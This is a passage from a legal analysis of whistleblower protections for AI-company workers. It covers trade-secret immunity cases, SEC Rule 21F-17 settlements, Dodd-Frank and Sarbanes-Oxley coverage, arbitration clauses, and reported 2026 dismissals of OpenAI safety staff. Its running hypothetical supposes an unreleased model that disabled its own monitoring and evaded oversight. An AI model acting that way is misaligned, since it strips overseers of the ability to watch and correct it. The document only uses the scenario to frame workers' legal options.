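An immunity helps a worker most if it ends a lawsuit early, before she has spent her savings on her defense. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), one of the first decisions on the provision, it did not end the suit early. Security cameras recorded Timothy Loftus, a manager at the disability insurer Unum, carrying documents out of its Massachusetts office in boxes and a bag. He refused to return them, and Unum sued him for misappropriating trade secrets and taking its property.

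Loftus asked the federal district court to dismiss the trade-secret claims. He said he had given the documents to his lawyer to pursue legal action over unlawful practices at Unum, a purpose the statute seems to protect. The judge refused because he treated the immunity as a defence that Loftus had to support with evidence, and nobody had yet established what the documents contained or whether Loftus planned to use them for anything else. Loftus had also not filed a whistleblower suit. The judge ordered him to give up the documents without keeping copies.

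Peter Menell, a law professor whose proposal Congress drew on when it wrote the immunity, argued in 2017 that the judge had misread it. He has a point. A worker usually has to show a lawyer the documents before she can tell whether she has a case, so the lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence of her purpose. But if courts had to accept every worker's stated purpose, anyone who took files to a competitor could claim the same one. The judge's worry was more understandable because nobody outside Loftus's side knew what was in the boxes.

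Another court applied the immunity at an earlier stage of the case. In *Christian v. Lannett Co.* (2018), a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a drug company's federal trade-secret claim against a former employee who had disclosed its documents to her own lawyer during a discrimination case. The discrimination case was already under way, so the judge could see why the lawyer had the documents. An AI worker who has only begun to look for a lawyer is closer to Loftus's position.

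Courts were hearing cases about workers who took their employers' documents long before 2016. Lawyers call the practice "self-help", and courts generally ask whether it was reasonable. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance Co.* (2008), the Sixth Circuit set out factors to weigh: how the employee got the documents, who received them, what they contained, why she handed them over, what the employer's privacy policy covered, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy. The employee in that case had given her lawyers insurance claim files unrelated to her complaint about unequal pay, and she lost.

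Mary Cafasso lost more heavily in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). She believed her employer, a defence contractor, was hiding inventions it had to disclose to the government. When she learned the company was eliminating her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. The files included messages with the company's lawyers, trade secrets belonging to other firms, and a patent application under a government secrecy order. She then brought a False Claims Act suit, and the company countersued for breach of her confidentiality agreement.

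In Cafasso's case, the Ninth Circuit saw "some merit" in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers who take documents, but did not decide whether to adopt one. It held that such an exception would not cover her "vast and indiscriminate" copying. To be protected, a worker would have to explain why she reasonably needed the documents to pursue her claim. Cafasso could not do so for most of what she took, and she had to pay $300,000 towards the company's legal fees.

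She explained that she had been in a hurry. That is a sympathetic point, since a worker who expects to lose her access by the end of the day cannot read everything before copying it. The court essentially answered that an exception broad enough to cover her would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against anyone who later filed a fraud suit.

Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at an internet bank in San Diego, did better in *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017). He reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators, and the bank countersued him for taking confidential files, some of which contained customers' information. He had handled the files insecurely, using his girlfriend's laptop and emailing material to his mother.

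The federal district court nevertheless refused to throw out his public-policy defence before trial. Erhart had found the files during his ordinary audit work, could connect them to the wrongdoing he suspected, and said he feared the bank would destroy evidence. The judge thought a jury might find his conduct reasonable, but did not rule that it was lawful. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million for what the bank had done to him, but in doing so it did not endorse the copying.

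Erhart had a stronger position than Cafasso because he could explain why he had taken the documents he did. The recipient also mattered. If Erhart had taken the same files to sell to another bank, his care in selecting them would have counted against him.

### Test results, memos, logs and model weights

A short set of evaluation results is the easiest material for the evaluator to justify handing over. She works with such results every day, and a few pages could show an official how often the model disabled its monitoring. She should still check what else they contain. Results from a test of hacking ability, for example, might include a working attack on somebody's software. An official can usually understand the failure without the attack, and may have no secure place to store it.

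Safety memos are often the best evidence of what managers knew and when, which can decide a fraud case. They are also more likely to include advice from the company's lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects that advice, and immunity under trade-secret law doesn't remove the privilege. The documents Cafasso took included privileged material. An employee who finds a company lawyer's name on a memo should ask her own lawyer about it before sending it to anyone.

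A worker may be tempted to copy too much from logs, because exporting a whole month is quicker than finding the relevant twenty minutes. The rest of the month may contain users' private conversations, customers' code or passwords. If she copies only the lines around the incident, the company may accuse her of choosing a misleading extract. She can prepare for that by writing down the file's name, location and date, so that an investigator can demand the complete version from the company.

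The same method may let her avoid copying anything. An official who knows which document to ask for can often get it with a subpoena, and the company then has a legal duty to preserve it. But someone at the company may delete the file before the subpoena arrives, as Erhart feared. A worker with a specific reason to expect this has a much better argument for taking a copy than one who only distrusts her employer.

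Trade-secret law and contract law can treat the disclosure of model weights differently. The trade-secret immunity has no limit on quantity, so read literally, it would cover a worker who gave the Attorney General a copy of the weights in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation. But the company could still sue her for breach of contract. Under the reasoning in *Cafasso*, she would then have to explain why she reasonably needed the weights to report that the monitoring was off, and it is hard to think of a good explanation. She would probably also have to get around access controls to copy the weights, and the immunity does not protect her for doing that. A thief might also steal the weights from her laptop before they reached the government.

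### When nobody has broken a law

The federal immunity does not apply if the evaluator thinks the model is dangerous but does not suspect that the company broke any law, however careful she is about the documents and the recipient. California's SB 53 protects some reports of dangers that violate no law, but it does not broaden the federal immunity.

The gap may be smaller in practice. The evaluator doesn't have to prove a violation or cite the exact statutory section. If the company had told investors that its monitoring was always on, or if a state law required the company to report the incident, she would have a suspicion she could explain to a judge. She would be wise to write that suspicion down when she reports, since *Unum* suggests that a court may later ask for evidence of her purpose.

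A worker can't treat a general fear as a "suspected" violation of law. A memo predicting that next year's model will be too capable to control might be extremely important and still reveal nothing unlawful. She could discuss the danger in general terms without disclosing a trade secret, and her only legal concern would then be her contract. Handing over the memo itself is riskier, because she would be relying on the public-policy defence in its weakest form.

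### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach in July, and Wang was a program manager. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

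In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the three denied any impropriety in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The site had published an article on the subject. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two other critics of the dismissals, quotes their position that they had never dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs".

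The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni had been working with other AI companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring and that, according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

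Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. According to Koch, she said she had opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI denied punishing the three researchers for their views. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns", it said in a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also praised the researchers' work and said it was finalizing contracts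 with outside safety assessors.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the former employees called the stated reasons pretexts. Neither side has published enough to settle whether they were. OpenAI has not said which documents or messages broke its rules, so outsiders cannot compare them with what Korbak's job allowed. The researchers' accounts are more specific, but they describe what managers said in private meetings. OpenAI may also know things it has chosen not to publish.

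Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong, since Koch points out that Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI did. It is closer to the truth for incidents with no outside victim, like the one our evaluator found.

### Why METR does not count as government

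Giving METR a trade secret doesn't meet the immunity's conditions, because METR's staff are neither government officials nor, in that role, the worker's attorneys. A federal employee who tests models for the Commerce Department would qualify as a recipient. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute would not, because the statute doesn't cover officials of foreign governments.

A worker might argue that telling METR counts as telling officials "indirectly". The argument has some force if METR has agreed to pass the document to a named official and keep it confidential until then. It has much less if she only wants METR's opinion, or hopes that its published report will attract a regulator's attention.

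The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument under a different statute in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). Boeing had fired two auditors for giving information to a Seattle newspaper. They argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected them because a news story could lead Congress or an agency to act. The court held that the Act protects reports only to the recipients it lists, which include federal agencies, members of Congress and supervisors but not the press.

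Korbak would have a simpler argument if OpenAI ever sued him over what he told METR. A company that asks an employee to share information with an evaluator has consented to the sharing, so he wouldn't need immunity for a disclosure his employer authorized. The dispute would be about what OpenAI had authorized, and written instructions listing what he could share would matter more than any whistleblower statute.

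Even with consent, he could lose his job, and a retaliation claim would need a statute that protects reports to an evaluator. None of the three has publicly described going to a government body.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists. News coverage up to that date had not mentioned a legal claim by any of the three whistleblowers, but they could have begun one without the press noticing, since arbitration is usually private and some agencies keep complaints confidential.

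## The securities rule against impeding reports

The public-policy defence and the trade-secret immunity help a worker after her company has sued her or threatened to. Rule 21F-17 can help her earlier, because it lets the SEC fine a company for contract terms that impede reports to the agency, even if the company never tries to use those terms. But the rule protects only reports about possible securities violations, and a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation.

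Rule 21F-17 is the last of seventeen rules that the SEC (2011) adopted to run the whistleblower programme created by the Dodd-Frank Act. The Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, created awards for people who report securities violations and barred employers from retaliating against them.

### The wording

Paragraph (a) of the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* provides that "No person" may take "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. It gives one example, "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement".

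"No person" covers more than employers and publicly traded companies. Bishop remarks in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the words could seemingly apply to anyone. The SEC has applied them to private companies, including Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company it fined $225,000 in 2023 over its separation agreements. An AI developer therefore can't avoid the rule by staying private.

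The SEC treats asking someone to sign a contract as an "action", so a violation can occur before anyone threatens to sue. The "individual" the rule protects could be a freelance tester, a customer or an investor, as well as an employee.

The rule covers only communication with the SEC's own staff. A contract that let a worker write to the SEC but forbade her to write to the California Attorney General would not break it, although the public-policy defence might still apply. The violation she reports only has to be "possible", so she doesn't need to prove it or even be right.

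The rule exempts confidentiality agreements about information gained from representing a client. A company's own lawyers usually cannot use the rule to pass on what their client told them.

Legal ethics rules normally stop a lawyer from contacting the employees of a company that has its own lawyers. Under paragraph (b), if an employee approaches the SEC first, the agency's staff may talk to her without asking the company's lawyers for consent.

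### Terms that impede without silencing anyone

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015 against KBR, an engineering company. KBR made witnesses in internal misconduct investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of the statement, and KBR had written it before Dodd-Frank became law. The company still paid a $130,000 penalty, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by KKC, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. KBR also agreed to try to contact the American employees who had signed and tell them they needed no permission to talk to the government.

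Requiring proof that a clause silenced someone would be impractical. A worker who obeys the clause never contacts the SEC, so the agency mostly hears from people who ignored it.

A contract with a carve-out may still violate the rule if another term undermines the carve-out. The separation agreements in the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc.* (2026) allowed departing staff to file a charge with the SEC or take part in its investigations, but the next sentence required them to give up any resulting award. About 148 people signed these agreements between July 2020 and June 2024 to receive severance pay.

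The SEC knew of no attempt by Foot Locker to enforce the waiver and no employee who had stayed silent because of it. It still found a violation, because Congress had designed the programme around financial incentives and the company was paying people to give theirs up. The Ninth Circuit had used similar reasoning in *Green*, when it refused to enforce a release that removed a whistleblower's reason to sue. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the SEC acted even though there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors.

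Foot Locker had begun removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it but had missed some templates. The company paid $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026).

Other companies' carve-outs failed for different reasons. J.P. Morgan Securities let clients who had accepted a settlement answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency first. The First Circuit had rejected much the same arrangement in *Astra*. D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, issued a policy in 2017 telling staff that they could report to regulators, but took years to change contracts that suggested they couldn't. An AI company that tells staff they can report to regulators but leaves its old NDAs unchanged is in a similar position.

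| Date | Company | What its agreements required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | KBR | Witnesses needed the legal department's permission to discuss internal investigations | $130,000 |
| September 2023 | Monolith Resources | Departing staff gave up whistleblower awards | $225,000 |
| September 2023 | D. E. Shaw | Staff kept information from all outsiders; about 400 leavers declared that they had filed no complaint with a government agency | $10 million |
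| January 2024 | J.P. Morgan Securities | Clients could not contact the SEC on their own initiative | $18 million |
| September 2024 | Seven companies, including Equifax and TransUnion | Staff gave up whistleblower awards | Over $3 million in total |
| January 2025 | Two Sigma | Leavers declared that they had filed no complaint with a government agency | $90 million, which also covered other violations |
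| May 2026 | Foot Locker | Departing staff gave up whistleblower awards | $148,000 |

Most of what lawyers know about the rule comes from settlements like these. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17*, a review article, uses the settled orders to work out which terms the agency objects to. Foot Locker did not admit the SEC's findings, and they bind nobody else. A company that contested a case could argue that the rule forbids impeding *communication*, and that someone who has given up an award can still communicate freely. That is a reasonable reading of the text. The SEC's answer is that fewer people will risk their careers without the prospect of an award. This is surely true, but a judge might think the agency was reading "impede" too broadly.

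Companies might also argue that Congress never authorised the rule. A federal judge in New York rejected that argument in *SEC v. Collector's Coffee*, where a company had made investors promise not to contact law enforcement. The rule's text covers a requirement to get permission before reporting, like KBR's, much more clearly than it covers an award waiver. Few companies would want to defend such a requirement in open court.

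### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager, settled with the SEC in January 2025, during Gary Gensler's last days as chair. The main part of the case is relevant to AI workers because it concerned a technical flaw that staff had noticed. The SEC found that the firm knew about weaknesses in its computer trading models and took years to fix them. This became a securities case because the firm owed duties to the clients whose money it invested using those models.

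The agency then brought no case under the rule for more than a year. Foot Locker was the first under Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, which says the case shows "clear continuity" with the earlier policy. PLI's *A Continuing Enforcement Priority?* (2026) likewise concludes that the SEC will keep pursuing such terms. One small settlement over a clause no longer in use is weak evidence for that. Debevoise's lawyers, quoted in Ervine's *SEC Enforcement* (2026), are more cautious, suggesting that the current SEC may bring fewer of these cases but will still act on language that its staff considers "clearly violative".

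The SEC has also lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. It brought 456 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2025, down more than 20%, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026). Nearly half of those dated from before the change of administration in January. An AI developer whose contracts impede reports to the SEC is still breaking the rule, but the SEC is less likely to pursue it than in 2024.

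### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Kohn (2024), the whistleblowers' lawyer, explains in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that the complaint asked the SEC to investigate the NDAs and any misconduct that employees "may have been intimidated from disclosing". A follow-up letter to Gensler on 1 July urged the SEC to act quickly.

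The whistleblowers alleged four main defects:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress intended for whistleblowers.

The allegation about consent was the most serious because it closely resembles what KBR did. *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (Shah, 2024) reports this allegation and the one about the missing exception. The award waiver resembles the one at Monolith. The secrecy term would stop an employee from showing the SEC the contract that broke the rule.

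The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing an NDA, including those with investors, as Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* notes. They also wanted a fine for each improper agreement and a notice telling current and former staff that they were free to report.

KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) calls the contracts illegal without qualification, as one would expect from the whistleblowers' law firm. The SEC's earlier cases support that view if the contracts contained what the whistleblowers alleged. But the exhibits are not public, and different employees may have signed different versions.

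OpenAI told the Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This did not fully answer the complaint, because dropping those terms would not remove a consent requirement from an employment contract, and a policy might not fix a contract that contradicts it, as D. E. Shaw found.

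Whistleblowers also gave a copy of the letter to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley, an Iowa Republican, has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for years. After his staff had twice asked OpenAI's staff for records, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August with questions to answer within two weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had agreed, and about any SEC investigations of the company since 2023.

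The question about permission was clever because any number above zero would have suggested that employees believed they needed the company's consent. Zero would have been harder to interpret, because employees might have had nothing to report or been afraid to ask.

No written reply from OpenAI to Grassley appears to be public, and there is no known SEC case against the company over these agreements. This doesn't mean the SEC approved of them, because it investigates confidentially and can close a file without an announcement. The agency may also still have time to act, since the usual limit for seeking a federal civil penalty is five years and OpenAI was using the exit papers in 2024.

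A fine would probably be small by OpenAI's standards. Former staff may have signed about 500 exit agreements. At Foot Locker's rate of about $1,000 per agreement, OpenAI would pay about $500,000. At D. E. Shaw's rate of roughly $25,000 per departing employee's release, it would pay $12.5 million, though D. E. Shaw's penalty also covered other contracts. For the people who signed, an order requiring OpenAI to write to every former employee might matter more than a fine.

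### When a safety problem is a securities problem

The evaluator, who found that an unreleased model had disabled its monitoring, can use the rule only if her report concerns a possible securities violation. That usually means reporting that the company misled investors.

Suppose the developer already knew about the incident when it sold shares this autumn, and told buyers in writing that it monitored every internal model at all times. The evaluator could then report possible securities fraud, because the company may have made a false statement that mattered to buyers. This applies to private companies too, since the federal law against securities fraud covers shares that never trade on an exchange. Her NDA would violate Rule 21F-17 if it forbade her to tell the SEC.

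The company could argue in its defence that the monitoring was off for only a few minutes and that no reasonable investor would care. That might defeat a fraud case, but the evaluator is reporting a *possible* violation and does not first have to prove that the lapse would matter to investors.

Now suppose the company never told investors anything about monitoring. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main clause on misleading statements in the SEC's antifraud rule, even if investors would have wanted the information. The silence must make some statement misleading. The model might be just as dangerous as in the first version, but the evaluator would have little to tell the SEC, and Rule 21F-17 would probably not protect her letter.

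Many real cases will fall between these two. Companies often warn investors that something "could" go wrong, and such a warning can mislead if it has already happened. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had found a software bug that exposed users' data and then filed reports stating that its risks had not materially changed. An AI developer could face the same argument if one of its models evaded oversight and, some months later, the company warned investors that its models "may" do so. The evaluator should therefore read what her company has told investors before deciding that the SEC is the wrong agency.

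She could also report the NDA itself. If it forbids all disclosure to government without the company's consent, it covers securities reports too, so it breaks the rule whatever her own concern is. The SEC could make the company rewrite it. KBR's revised statement allowed employees to report possible violations of any federal law to any government agency, which goes well beyond what Rule 21F-17 requires. A carve-out that broad would cover many safety reports, but not one about a danger that involves no legal violation.

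### Enforcement and awards

Only the SEC can bring a case for breaking Rule 21F-17, so a worker cannot sue her employer for damages under it. She can still use the rule as a defence, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act or the SEC's rules. The rule would also support the public-policy defence by giving the judge a well-defined policy to cite.

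She may also earn an award under the conditions set out in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). She must volunteer original information to the SEC, and the information must lead to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The agency then pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. If the SEC collected $20 million from an AI developer for misleading investors about safety, she could receive between $2 million and $6 million. When the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the SEC generally presumes she should get the full 30%.

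Unreasonable delay in reporting or taking part in the misconduct can reduce the award. Reporting internally is optional, but it can increase the award. The evaluator has already told her manager, which would count in her favour, but she should not wait indefinitely to see what he does.

Because of the $1 million threshold, a worker who reports only an unlawful NDA will seldom receive an award. The penalties against KBR, Monolith and Foot Locker were all far below that amount. An award is more likely if the SEC also finds fraud.

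The total payout varies from year to year. The SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), but only about $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2026 it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, still describes the agency as increasingly stingy, though whistleblowers' lawyers have an interest in larger awards. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, including some 12,000 from two people. Even excluding those two, most people who submit tips never receive an award.

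### Who can sue for retaliation

The evaluator's protection from dismissal depends on whether she wrote to the SEC before the company punished her. The leading case is *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he had told the SEC anything. He sued under Dodd-Frank's rule against retaliation and lost.

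The Supreme Court relied on the Act's definition of a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission". Somers had told only his managers, so he did not qualify. The SEC had taken the opposite view in its rules, but the Court held that the statute was too clear to allow that. The result is a little perverse, because it gives an employee a reason to go to the government before letting her company fix the problem, when most companies would prefer to hear about it first.

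The evaluator has told only her manager. If the company fired her tomorrow, Dodd-Frank would not protect her, even if she were right about the fraud. She would first have to report to the SEC in writing and reasonably believe that she was describing a possible securities violation. If she were then fired for reporting, she could sue in federal court and recover double her lost pay. The Act also covers private employers, so an OpenAI employee could bring such a suit.

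The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report internally or to the federal government. An employee qualifies if she reasonably believes that she is reporting fraud on shareholders, a breach of the SEC's rules or certain other federal frauds. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that she need not prove that her employer intended to retaliate. She need only show that her report contributed to her dismissal, unless the employer can show that it would have fired her anyway. She must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and can recover her lost pay but not double that amount. Companies cannot force these claims into arbitration.

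If a worker tells her manager only that "the model switched off its monitoring", she has made a safety report, which is probably not protected. She has a much better claim if she adds that the company has assured investors that this can't happen. Lawyers for AI workers might reasonably advise them to mention such assurances in their emails to managers.

### Which AI developers Sarbanes-Oxley covers

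Sarbanes-Oxley applies mostly to public companies. This used to be its main weakness for AI workers, because several leading developers were private, but that changed considerably in 2026.

The Act's whistleblower section covers companies whose securities are registered under the Exchange Act and companies that must file regular reports with the SEC. For a company going public, the reporting duty begins when the SEC declares its registration statement effective, not when the company files a draft. The section also covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent company's accounts.

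Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been publicly traded for years. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its American staff have this protection, but American courts have generally not extended it to people working abroad. Someone in Liguori's position in London would have to rely mainly on British law.

xAI became part of a public company in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as its owner, and SpaceX went public that month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic followed in November. Its registration statement became effective on 18 November and its shares began trading the next day, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Its employees' Sarbanes-Oxley protection therefore dates from 18 November, more than five months after the company filed its first confidential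 draft.

If Anthropic had fired an employee in October for an internal report, the Act would not have protected her, because the company was not yet public. If she made the report in October and the company fired her in December, she probably has a claim, because the Act restricts what a public company does to its staff and Anthropic was public when it fired her. Anthropic's lawyers could argue that the report must also come after the company went public.

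OpenAI is still private. In June, it announced that it had submitted a confidential registration statement (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In an interview, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In November, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected it to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until OpenAI goes public, an employee who tells only her manager about a possible fraud generally is not protected by either Act.

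The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October illustrate the gap. None has publicly described reporting to the SEC, so Dodd-Frank would not cover them under *Digital Realty*. Sarbanes-Oxley would not normally cover them either, since OpenAI was private. Even at a public company, they would have had to tie their concerns to something like shareholder fraud, but their published accounts are about safety and outside evaluators.

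Some contractors' employees may also have protection. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The workers in that case helped manage mutual funds that had no employees of their own, and some lower courts have read the decision narrowly. A tester at a small private firm that evaluates models for Anthropic could cite *Lawson*, but she would have a stronger claim under Dodd-Frank if she had already written to the SEC.

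Going public also makes more safety concerns relevant to the SEC. A listed developer has to publish a prospectus, quarterly reports and warnings about its risks, and its executives often talk to investors. An employee can compare each statement about safety with what she sees at work. A cautious company may respond by promising less, which would be more honest but would leave its staff with fewer securities violations to report.

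## Why an arbitration clause does not stop a report or an investigation

The arbitration clause the evaluator signed when she joined covers legal disputes between her and the company. It doesn't require her to take every complaint about the company to an arbitrator, though she could easily believe it does. A letter telling the California Attorney General that a model disabled its monitoring is not such a dispute, and the Attorney General, who never signed the contract, isn't bound by it.

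Arbitration can still hinder a report. If a worker has also signed a non-disparagement clause, the company can ask an arbitrator to enforce it and may get an order against her within a week. Meta obtained such an order against a former executive in 2025.

### The Federal Arbitration Act

Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925 because judges often refused to enforce arbitration agreements. Section 2 makes these agreements "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" except on grounds, such as fraud or duress, that would invalidate any contract. If a worker sues over a dispute her arbitration clause covers, the company can ask the judge to halt the lawsuit and send her to arbitration.

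A worker who reports an incident to an agency makes no legal claim of her own against the company and seeks no money from it, so an arbitrator would have nothing to rule on.

The Supreme Court came close to saying that an arbitration clause does not stop a report or an investigation in *Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane* (1991). Robert Gilmer's job at a brokerage required him to register with the New York Stock Exchange on a form that contained an arbitration clause. After the brokerage dismissed him in 1987, at age 62, he filed an age discrimination charge with the EEOC and then sued. The Court sent his lawsuit to arbitration.

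Gilmer argued that arbitration would undermine the EEOC's work. The Court replied that a worker in his position "will still be free to file a charge with the EEOC", although he could not take his own claim to court. It added that the agency could investigate age discrimination without a charge, using information from any source. Nobody in the case had tried to block a charge, but the Court relied on these points to explain why enforcing the arbitration clause would not harm the public. An employer that cites *Gilmer* in favour of arbitration can therefore hardly ignore them.

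### When the agency sues

*EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) concerned what an agency may do after a worker reports to it. Eric Baker agreed to arbitration when he applied for a job at the restaurant chain. Soon after he started, he had a seizure at work, and the company dismissed him shortly afterward. He filed a charge with the agency but never began an arbitration. The EEOC then sued Waffle House in its own name under the Americans with Disabilities Act. It asked for an injunction against the company's practices and for Baker to receive his job back, his lost pay and damages.

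The Fourth Circuit allowed the EEOC to seek the injunction but not the remedies for Baker, because he had agreed to pursue those in arbitration. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. The majority wrote, "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." Congress had authorised the EEOC to seek these remedies, and the agency controlled the lawsuit and did not need Baker's consent.

The dissenters objected that the EEOC could now win for Baker in court what he had promised to seek only from an arbitrator. That objection is reasonable when applied to money, but it has little force against an investigation or an order to stop breaking the law, because Baker had no power to bargain those away. The majority also doubted that its decision would disrupt arbitration much, since the EEOC had received almost 80,000 charges in the 2000 fiscal year and filed only 291 lawsuits. That low rate is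 less reassuring for workers, most of whom can expect an agency to read their report but never sue.

### Securities, state and labour regulators

The SEC has its own statutory powers to investigate and sue, and it is not a party to AI developers' employment contracts, so an arbitration clause cannot stop it from pursuing a company that misled investors about safety. A company that used the clause to discourage someone from writing to the SEC would also risk breaking Rule 21F-17.

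California's courts have applied *Waffle House* to state officials. The Attorney General, several city attorneys and the state Labor Commissioner sued Uber and Lyft for treating drivers as independent contractors. The companies asked to arbitrate the claims seeking money for drivers, because the drivers had signed arbitration clauses. The state Court of Appeal refused in 2023, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2024. The Attorney General should be equally free to enforce SB 53 against a developer even if all its employees have agreed to arbitrate.

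The National Labor Relations Board goes further and objects to some of the clauses themselves. In *Prime Healthcare Paradise Valley* (2019), it held that an employer breaks the law if employees would reasonably read its arbitration agreement as barring charges to the Board. An employee without a lawyer may think a clause sending "all claims of any kind" to arbitration bars such charges. The usual fix is to add a sentence stating that employees can still go to government agencies.

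The argument is weaker where an agency acts more like a judge than an investigator. *Preston v. Ferrer* (2008) involved a California law that sent certain entertainment-industry disputes to the Labor Commissioner first. The Supreme Court held that the parties' arbitration agreement prevailed because the Commissioner would only have decided a private dispute between them. The Court distinguished that role from the Commissioner's independent power to investigate and correct violations, which it left alone. A worker who asks an agency to award her unpaid wages may therefore end up in arbitration, but sending the same agency evidence of a violation does not put her there.

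The reasoning also weakens when a worker sues on the government's behalf, as California allows for labour violations. In *Viking River Cruises v. Moriana* (2022), the Supreme Court let a company send the part of such a suit about the employee's own treatment to arbitration. *Waffle House* also left open how far an agency can seek money for someone who has already settled or arbitrated her claim. These problems affect who receives compensation and who decides on it, but they don't prevent a worker from making a report.

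### How emergency arbitration works

A company that wants to silence a former employee could ask a judge for an injunction. Judges are reluctant to ban speech before anyone has decided whether it is unlawful, and a public court file would attract the attention the company hoped to avoid.

An arbitration clause gives the company another way to seek a quick order. Under the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of arbitrators, a party can ask for urgent relief before the main arbitrator is in place. The AAA normally appoints an emergency arbitrator within one business day. That arbitrator can issue an interim order on limited evidence, and the order may remain in force until a full hearing many months later.

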